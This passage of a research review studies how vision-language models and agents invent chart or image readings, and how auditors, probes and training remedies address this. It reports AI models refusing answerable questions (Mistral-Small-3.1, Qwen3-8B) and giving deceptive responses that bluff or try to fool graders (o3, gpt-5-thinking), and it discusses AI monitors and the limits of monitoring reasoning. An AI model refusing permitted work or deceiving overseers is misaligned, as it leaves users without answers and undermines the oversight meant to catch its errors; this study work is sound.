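The researchers also built an auditing system called DRIFT. It lists an agent's claims, records which later steps depend on them, and classifies the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. In the French trace, DRIFT would classify the support for "nuclear is the top line" as missing, and the final answer depends on that claim.

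On 1,000 of the traces, DRIFT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its underlying model had an F1 score of 55% for finding the faulty steps, compared with 22% when the same model simply read the whole trace. Current AI auditors can often tell that something in a trace went wrong, but they seldom find where it started. DRIFT with Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the first faulty step in only 24% of traces, and none of the other models did better.

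### Audits of web and medical agents

An error in a web agent's trace can look like prior knowledge overriding a page. In *See and Remember*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent from two Qwen models and tested it in November 2025 on 680 questions about live websites. They classified an error as a hallucination if the answer contained a fact missing from the information the agent had collected. They describe such errors as the agent "overriding" what the page shows with invented details, and attribute them to tension between the page and the model's prior knowledge.

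One question was which team came second in basketball's 2025 FIBA Asia Cup. The tournament's row in the results table listed Australia first, China second and Iran third. The researchers class the answer "Japan" as a hallucination because Japan isn't in that row, and "Australia" as a reasoning error because the agent would have used the right row but the wrong column.

"Japan" isn't clear evidence of recall, though. A model trained before the tournament couldn't have known the result, so it may have guessed a likely team. The page also covers earlier tournaments, so the agent could have read the wrong row. The classification shows that the 2025 results don't support the answer, but not why the agent gave it.

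A larger audit covers medical systems in which several AI agents discuss a case. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) derived ten types of failure from a sample of 3,600 transcripts. An AI auditor then checked 14,400 cases, some text-only and others with medical images. In 16.63% of cases, an agent stated a fact or described a visual detail that the case didn't support. The rate was 36.14% on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images.

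Ignoring a required input was less common, at 4.59% overall, but reached 16.26% on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. In one such case, the agent was asked whether a structure marked in the image was a particular component of amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit. It replied with a general statement about amyloid and never discussed the marked structure. This is close to a modality shortcut, and the trace contains some positive evidence of one because the reply would fit any image on the subject.

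In another case, an agent chose the correct answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a scene from an operation. The other agents built on this description instead of checking the image, and all of them eventually agreed on a wrong answer. Such checking seems rare, since in 98.42% of cases at least one agent repeated an earlier view instead of re-examining the evidence.

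Zhu and colleagues compared their auditor with the majority verdict of three medical experts on 400 examples, 40 for each type of failure. The auditor's F1 score was 0.919 for ignored inputs and 0.743 for unsupported observations. The first score is encouraging after the near-total disagreement over modality shortcuts in *Silent Failures*. The auditor may have been helped by a narrower question, since it only had to decide whether a reply used the required input or fell back on a generic answer.

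### Monitoring what a model writes to itself

Models sometimes write explicitly in their reasoning that evidence is missing. If the French agent had written "the legend is cut off, so I'll use the figure I remember", readers wouldn't have to infer where the number came from.

OpenAI used an AI monitor to look for such mismatches in a large sample of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. On a separate set of examples, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive (precision), and it flagged 84% of all the deceptive responses (recall).

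If the monitor's 81% precision and 84% recall held for ordinary conversations, the true deception rate for gpt-5-thinking would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%. But precision falls when deception is rarer. If only 1% of responses were deceptive, the monitor would correctly flag 0.84% of all responses, and the other 1.26% it flagged would be false alarms, so its precision would be 40%.

The monitor covered many kinds of deception, so these rates don't measure how often models invent chart readings. One kind, deciding not to cite sources despite instructions to do so, was more common in gpt-5-thinking than in o3. OpenAI found that in many of those cases no relevant sources existed.

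In April 2026, OpenAI added results from 13 evaluations of monitors for GPT-5. Monitors given the model's reasoning did substantially better than those given only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. For the French chart, a monitor without the reasoning would receive only a crop, two searches and a number.

Even full access wouldn't help if the agent misidentified the nuclear line and sincerely described what it thought it saw, because its reasoning and answer would match. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) also reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which limits what a trace can show.

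### Looking for the failure inside the network

An alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether linear probes could detect that a model was answering without relying on the picture, even when it had one. The study used two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and questions from VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

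To label the examples, they asked the model each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the response it gave with the image as a mirage. If it said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the response it gave with the image as genuine use of the image. They discarded unclear cases.

GPT-4o-mini then reworded each question four times. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage and another didn't, although the image and the meaning were the same. The researchers trained probes on these pairs so that the probes couldn't predict the label from the subject of the question. They also trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses to check whether the wording alone could predict the label. Random guessing would score 50%.

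| Model | Test | Classifier using words | Linear probe | Probe on the difference made by the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| | MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| | MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The ordinary linear probe was clearly better than the word classifier on VQA-RAD, but its advantage on the other tests was sometimes only 1 to 3 points. The probe in the last column scored much higher. Its input was the change in the model's internal activity when the researchers added the image. This result may be partly circular, because they had also assigned the labels by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

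The labels can also be wrong. A model might say that a chest X-ray shows no pneumonia both when it is given a healthy X-ray and when it is given no image. The method could label this answer a mirage even if the model examined the X-ray carefully. Charts that agree with known facts pose the same problem.

The probes detected no signal in the image encoder or in the layers that connect it to the language model. If the labels are roughly right, whatever distinguishes these responses arises later, in the language model.

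Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages take two forms. In one, the model works out the answer from the question's wording and ignores the image. In the other, it behaves internally as if it had seen an image with invented content. To find out where wording helps, they measured how much a question raises the log probability of the correct answer *a*\*, compared with a bare prompt such as "What is the answer?":

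$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the wording made the correct answer more likely on both tests, but it made the correct answer less likely on VQA-RAD, where the average was −0.41. GPT-5-mini also classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers infer that most mirages on VQA-RAD come from invented images, and that mirages on the other two tests have a mixture of causes.

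They present this as a hypothesis because all their evidence is correlational. Testing it would mean changing the internal activity that the probes detect and checking whether the model then starts or stops answering from the picture.

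## Which remedies work, and what they show about the cause

A remedy can also help show why models ignore charts. If telling a model to follow the chart is enough, the model could already read it. If the model improves only after practice at reading legends and values, misreading was at least part of the problem. If it invents fewer answers once training rewards it for reporting that an input is missing, the earlier rewards probably favored invented answers. These inferences are uncertain because most remedies change several things at once. For example, training on chart questions can improve a model's reading and also make it rely more on what it reads.

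### Telling the model which source to trust

Lee and colleagues reran CVLAT, their test with charts that contradict known facts, with two new instructions. The first was to treat the chart as the truth even if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The second was to put that knowledge first when the chart contradicted it. The table shows each model's reliance index, which is negative if the model favours the facts and positive if it favours the chart. The last column lists the instructions that clearly moved the model in the intended direction.

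| Model | Told to trust facts | No instruction | Told to trust the chart | Instructions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.497 | +0.669 | +0.910 | Both |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.268 | +0.172 | +0.784 | Both |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −0.687 | +0.325 | +0.711 | Both |
| Gemma-4-26B | −0.081 | +0.208 | +0.548 | Both |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.354 | +0.310 | +0.405 | Both |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.839 | +0.892 | +0.920 | Facts |
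| GPT-5.5 | −0.537 | +0.247 | +0.185 | Facts |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.264 | −0.496 | +0.600 | Chart |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.036 | −0.358 | +0.375 | Chart |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.107 | +0.048 | +0.326 | Chart |
| Llama4-Maverick | −0.107 | −0.106 | +0.234 | Chart |
| Llama4-Scout | −0.524 | −0.339 | +0.077 | Chart |
| Grok-4.3 | −0.263 | −0.293 | −0.127 | Chart |
| Grok-4.20 | −0.473 | −0.594 | −0.262 | Chart |
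| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.055 | +0.120 | +0.297 | Neither |

Twelve of the fifteen models clearly did better when told to trust the chart. Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost no room to improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by too little to rule out chance.

Qwen3-VL-32B changed the most, from −0.496 to +0.600. An added instruction can't improve a model's vision or erase a fact it has learned, so this model must have been able to follow many of the charts it had been overriding. The two Grok models still favoured the facts even when instructed to trust the chart. That fits the misreading view, because they had read only about a third of the anonymised charts correctly.

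The instruction to trust facts made the two larger Qwen models follow the chart more instead of less. Their median answer length also rose, from 7 tokens to 212 for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 3 to 136 for Qwen3-VL-235B. For a chart of countries' GDP, the 32B model had answered only "(a)" without the instruction, but with it the model first described the chart and read values from it. Lee and colleagues suggest that checking for a contradiction made the models examine the chart. They call this evidence suggestive, partly because the instruction applied only if a model noticed a conflict.

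If they are right, some of what looks like override comes from answering too quickly. The index would also be harder to interpret, because it adjusts for how well a model reads anonymised charts, and Lee and colleagues measured that ability only with the ordinary prompt. If a new instruction makes a model write more and read better, the improvement shows up in the index as a stronger preference for the chart.

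An instruction can also fail badly on a single question, as one did with GPT-5.5. A bar chart of technology companies' revenue contradicted the facts about whether IBM was ahead of Facebook, and the model had to judge a statement comparing the two. It gave the chart's answer 100% of the time when the names were hidden and 97% of the time when they were visible, but only 29% of the time when told to trust the chart. The instruction mentions conflicts with known facts, which may have led the model to use a fact it otherwise wouldn't have. This was an extreme case, since GPT-5.5's average index barely changed.

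An instruction to trust the chart also helps little when the chart lacks the answer. The French electricity chart has no legend entry for nuclear power, so the prompt has to allow the model to abstain. But a model allowed to abstain can do so too often. Mistral-Small-3.1 began refusing most questions that it could have answered from the pages supplied.

### Explaining before answering

Lee and colleagues also tested prompting the models to describe what they looked at in the chart, extract the relevant values, and then explain their calculation. They used this prompt on VLAT, whose charts mostly agree with known facts, and on reVLAT, the version with randomised data.

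| Test | Average, direct answer | Average, explanation first | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 67.8% | 80.8% | 13.0 |
| reVLAT | 59.9% | 77.0% | 17.1 |

(These averages are calculated from the fifteen models' published scores.)

The gain on VLAT can't come from relying less on prior knowledge, because prior knowledge usually gives the right answer there. Better chart reading is a more likely cause, and it probably accounts for most of the gain on reVLAT too. The gain on reVLAT is 4 points larger, which may reflect less reliance on prior knowledge. CVLAT would have been a better test of whether that reliance fell, but Lee and colleagues did not try this prompt on it.

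The models that gained most on reVLAT had started with low scores. Grok-4.3 rose from 34% to 72%, Grok-4.20 from 38% to 71%, and GPT-5.5 from 66% to 88%. Gemini-3.1-Pro stayed at 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 80% to 73% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 68% to 65%, so a fixed template for explanations doesn't suit every model.

In ChartHal, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that more reasoning effort hardly helped GPT-5, which gave one more correct response out of 1,062. GPT-5-nano gained about 2 points, o4-mini gained less than half a point, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that when a model has misread a chart, further reasoning often builds on the mistake.

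The two findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues compared immediate answers with explained ones, whereas Wang and colleagues increased the reasoning of models that already reasoned by default. The questions also differed. About 77% of ChartHal's questions have no answer in the chart, and reading the values more carefully won't help a model that answers anyway.

### Discounting what the model would say anyway

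Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues published in 2024, changes how a model chooses each word and requires no retraining. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image *I* and once with a distorted copy *I*′, usually made by adding noise. An answer that scores well even with the distorted copy probably owes its score to prior knowledge or to the wording of the question, so the method subtracts part of that score:

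$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid I, Q) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid I', Q)$$

Here ℓ is the model's ordinary score (logit) for the next word *y*, *Q* is the question, and α sets the strength of the correction. Another rule excludes words that were very unlikely given the real image.

Suppose a model sees the chart in which Mars is larger than Jupiter, and α is 1:

| Candidate | Score with the real chart | Score with the distorted chart | Corrected score |
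|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 |
| Mars | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2 × 2.5 − 0.8 = 4.2 |

If "Jupiter" and "Mars" are the only candidates, the ordinary scores give "Jupiter" a probability of 62%. After the correction, "Mars" is more likely, at 73%, because the real chart raised its score by 1.7 and Jupiter's by only 0.2.

This works only if the chart had some effect on the scores. If the model couldn't read the bubbles, "Mars" might score 0.9 instead of 2.5 with the real chart. Its corrected score would be 1.0, and "Jupiter" would still win. The method should therefore help with override but do little for misreading.

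The correction could even discourage abstention. A model may be more likely to answer "I can't tell" when given the noisy copy, as Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B were with noisy photographs. It would then lower the score of that reply, even if the original chart lacked the answer.

WoodPecker, another method that needs no retraining, corrects an answer after the model has written it. It uses separate vision models, including object detectors, to check the answer against the image. It should help most when the original model is poor at recognizing what is in the image.

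Wang and colleagues tried both methods on ChartHal in 2025, along with HA-DPO, which retrains the model. They mainly used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weak open model from 2023.

| Model and remedy | Score | Acceptable responses out of 1,062 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.14% | 44 |
| With HA-DPO | 4.05% | 43 |
| With visual contrastive decoding | 6.78% | 72 |
| With WoodPecker | 11.21% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.24% | 576 |
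| With WoodPecker | 51.41% | 546 |

(The counts are calculated from the percentages.)

WoodPecker's larger gain suggests that poor vision was a bigger problem for LLaVA-1.5-7B than prior knowledge. But the scores combine ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, so the gain might also come from removing unsupported claims, which makes answers more cautious. The model still failed on almost nine questions in ten.

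The result for Qwen2.5-VL-72B shows the risk of correcting a model with a weaker tool. Detectors designed for everyday objects may not recognize a legend or an axis, and a wrong correction can make a correct answer wrong. Wang and colleagues describe HA-DPO as harmful too, but its score fell by only one response, which is better described as no visible effect.

### Training on pairs of answers

HA-DPO applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, to pairs of image descriptions. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) explains how HA-DPO's developers made the pairs. The vision-language model first described an image in detail. GPT-4 then used detailed notes about the image to find and correct the hallucinations, and rewrote the descriptions so that the good and bad versions had the same style. Without this rewriting, the model could have learned to imitate GPT-4's style instead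 of its accuracy.

For a preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model's current probability of giving an answer, π₀ is its probability before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pair affects the model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22.

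The loss formula does not require the model to use the image, so what the model learns depends on how the preferred and rejected answers differ. If the preferred answers are always more cautious, for example, the model can reduce the loss by becoming more cautious in general. Wang and colleagues suspect that HA-DPO failed on charts because it needs good examples from the same domain, which existing datasets lack.

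Newer methods use different pairs of answers. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (June 2026) introduces ViPSy, which uses synthetic images and a visual cue to construct better and worse answers. During training, the model sees only the original image and question, so it has to learn to produce the better answer without those aids. The paper also compares earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On one hallucination measure, where lower is better, HA-DPO scored 39.0 and the newer OPA-DPO scored 8.6. HA-DPO's failure on charts is therefore weak evidence about what preference training can do now, though a good score on general images doesn't guarantee a good one on charts.

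*When Prompts Override Vision* (April 2026) uses preference training against a different problem. It first introduces HalluScope, a test designed to separate the causes of hallucination. It concludes that models hallucinate mainly because they rely too much on the text of the prompt and on learned expectations about which objects appear together, rather than because of the limits of the image encoder. For example, a model might assume that a picture of a kitchen contains a refrigerator.

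The study then trains models with HalluVL-DPO, which uses a large set of synthetic pairs and accounts for how informative each pair is. The trained models were better at rejecting questions that assumed something false about the image, and they kept their general abilities. This result fits the study's diagnosis, since the training targeted how models use the prompt, not the image encoder. It doesn't rule out other causes, because training on such pairs could also make a model more willing to contradict the user.

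### Rewarding a model for admitting that something is missing

OpenAI's training of gpt-5-thinking addresses the incentive to bluff more directly. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some tasks required writing code without the necessary access, some involved a web browser or another tool that was switched off or returned errors, and others were missing something the user had referred to, such as an image.

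In a task like this, guessing can earn a reward only by fooling the grader, while admitting the problem earns one every time. After this training, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses much less often than o3:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |

Deceptive answers about missing scientific charts fell even more. These results are good evidence that rewards matter, though o3 and gpt-5-thinking also differ in other ways. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without these tasks.

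The improvement was largest on tests that closely resembled the training, in that both removed the images from a set of questions. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, and GPT-5 still did poorly on ChartHal's questions about missing information. The model may have learned to recognise a missing file without learning to check whether a chart contains the answer.

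Even the narrower lesson didn't last. GPT-5.2 tried to answer questions about missing charts far more often than GPT-5.1 did. OpenAI's tests also don't measure how often the models refuse questions they could have answered. The missing-image test contains no intact charts, and the AbstentionBench figure counts only cases where the model should have abstained, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on both.

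### Practising the weakest steps of chart reading

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues used LegendBench to test whether training in chart reading helps. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B for the same amount, one on randomly chosen LegendBench questions and the other mainly on the model's weakest skills, matching legend entries to marks and reading values. They tested both versions on new LegendBench questions and on ChartQA.

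| Measure | Before training | Random practice | Practice on weak skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LegendBench questions | 58.0% | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| Complete chains of questions | 14.2% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Reading the legend | 75.5% | 80.3% | 83.6% |
| Matching entries to marks | 52.9% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
| Reading values | 43.6% | 49.0% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning | 47.1% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| ChartQA | 83.8% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

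Matching improved by 16 points with targeted practice and by 9 with random practice. Since these questions are about the chart and often use invented data, the model must have gotten better at reading charts, or at least those in LegendBench. This supports the view that poor reading causes many wrong answers. The half-point gain on ChartQA is too small to show much about other charts.

Training a model to read charts better leaves it with less to fill in, but doesn't teach it what to do when information is still missing. Zhang and colleagues report no abstention scores after the training. Those scores would have been useful because Qwen3-8B had abstained too readily before it. Its original scores imply that for every 100 unanswerable questions, it correctly abstained on 86 but also refused about 78 questions that it could have answered from the chart. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6-sol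 is less than one refusal, so a model can recognise missing legend entries without refusing many answerable questions.

Training on answerable charts could make a model abstain too rarely instead. That might be why the chart-specialised models in LegendBench never abstained correctly, but they also read the legends very badly, so it isn't clear that their training was the cause. A better test would mix complete charts with ones that lack a needed entry, and score both abstaining when the chart has the answer and answering when it doesn't as mistakes.

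### Switching off the heads that copy the prompt

Another way to find the cause is to change a specific part of the network and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts that contain a false number. For example, they showed a model a picture of three waterlilies and asked it to "Describe the four waterlilies". They used pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked directly, so poor counting alone would not explain a wrong description.

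The models usually corrected the false number in the prompt when the picture showed two to four objects, but with more than four they repeated it in as many as 80% to 90% of cases, for example describing fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident about larger counts, and in two of the three models, lower confidence correlated moderately with repeating the false number. This pattern fits the idea that models rely on other sources when the visual evidence is weak, even if they can give the right answer when nothing contradicts it.

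The researchers then switched off attention heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, so that it no longer carried information about the particular prompt. They ranked the heads by how often switching them off changed the answer from the false number to the true one, then switched off the top few together.

| Model | Heads switched off | Repeated the false number | Gave the true number |
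|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

The change did little harm to ordinary counting. On questions about how many objects a picture contained, LLaVA-OneVision improved by 4 points and the other two models changed by about 1 point.

Rudman and colleagues then switched off the same heads and tested the models on prompts with false colours, such as a request to describe a "purple banana" when the banana was yellow. With the heads on, the models had accepted the false colour in 80% to 99% of cases. With them off, the rate fell to 5% for LLaVA-OneVision, 20% for Qwen2-VL and 45% for Janus-Pro. The researchers had chosen the heads using prompts about numbers rather than colours, so this is good evidence that the heads copy information from the prompt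 in general.

These experiments show that a model can have the right visual information and still take its answer from another source, but that source was the prompt, not the model's memory. A question about which planet is larger contains no false claim to copy, so switching off these heads may not stop a model from answering "Jupiter" from memory.

The location of the heads is another reason for caution. The most influential heads were in the first layer of all three models, whereas the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found necessary for answering from memory were mostly in the second half of the network. The two teams tested different models and tasks, but they may well have found different mechanisms.

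For charts, this remedy is more relevant to questions with a false premise. It requires access to the model's internals, so people without that access can't apply it to a closed model. Rudman and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold for models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Dividing the work among agents

A system can also give the model more evidence and check what it writes. In *ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system of four AI agents to analyze tables and figures from scientific papers. A planner divides the task into steps, a second agent gathers information with search, vision and other tools, a third writes the analysis, and a critic suggests corrections.

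The researchers compared this system, Anagent, with a single model on 120 tables and figures, using Qwen3-VL-8B for both. Anagent made 32.65% fewer hallucination errors and 11.94% fewer perception errors, such as misreading a number or a trend. These reductions are relative, so if 50 of 100 analyses by the single model had contained a hallucination, about 34 of Anagent's would still contain one.

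Hallucinations fell almost three times as much as perception errors, which suggests that the system filled gaps with retrieved information instead of inventing it, while its reading of the figures improved only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern when it gained reverse image search and relied less on prior knowledge. However, the information the first system retrieved included text from the rest of the paper, so an analysis may be accurate without making much use of the figure. Fewer hallucinations therefore don't necessarily mean closer attention to the image.

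Guo and colleagues also tested whether the gains came only from more computing power. The score below measures how closely an analysis written with Qwen3-VL-4B resembles the one the paper's authors wrote.

| Method | Model calls per task | Time, relative to one answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 1.0× | 26.76 |
| Best of ten answers | 10 | 7.1× | 27.03 |
| Repeated self-correction | 10 | 7.5× | 26.79 |
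| One agent with all the tools | 5.5 | 7.3× | 22.87 |
| Anagent without training | 6.6 | 6.2× | 28.73 |
| Anagent after fine-tuning | 6.8 | 6.4× | 36.02 |

Giving the model ten attempts hardly helped, even though the researchers used the authors' text to pick the best one. Repeated self-correction helped even less. Both methods can draw only on the model's prior knowledge and its reading of the input, so they can't supply missing evidence. This fits ChartHal's finding that more reasoning does little for a model that has misread a chart. Tools alone weren't enough either, since a single agent with all of them did worse than a model with none.

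Fine-tuning brought the largest gain, but the training examples were analyses written by papers' authors, so the model may partly have learned to write like them. Ratings by human experts are a better check on accuracy. In six fields, experts rated how well analyses were grounded in the evidence. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 58.5% on its own and 72.2% with Anagent, while the papers' authors averaged 92.7%.

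The critic was less reliable. With small models without special training, adding it could make the results worse, because the models were poor at judging their own work. A critic can't correct a mistake if it misreads the figure in the same way as the writer.

Guo and colleagues left tables and figures with missing information out of their test. Anagent's results therefore don't show whether it would abstain when a legend entry or table cell is missing, or search until it found a plausible number elsewhere.
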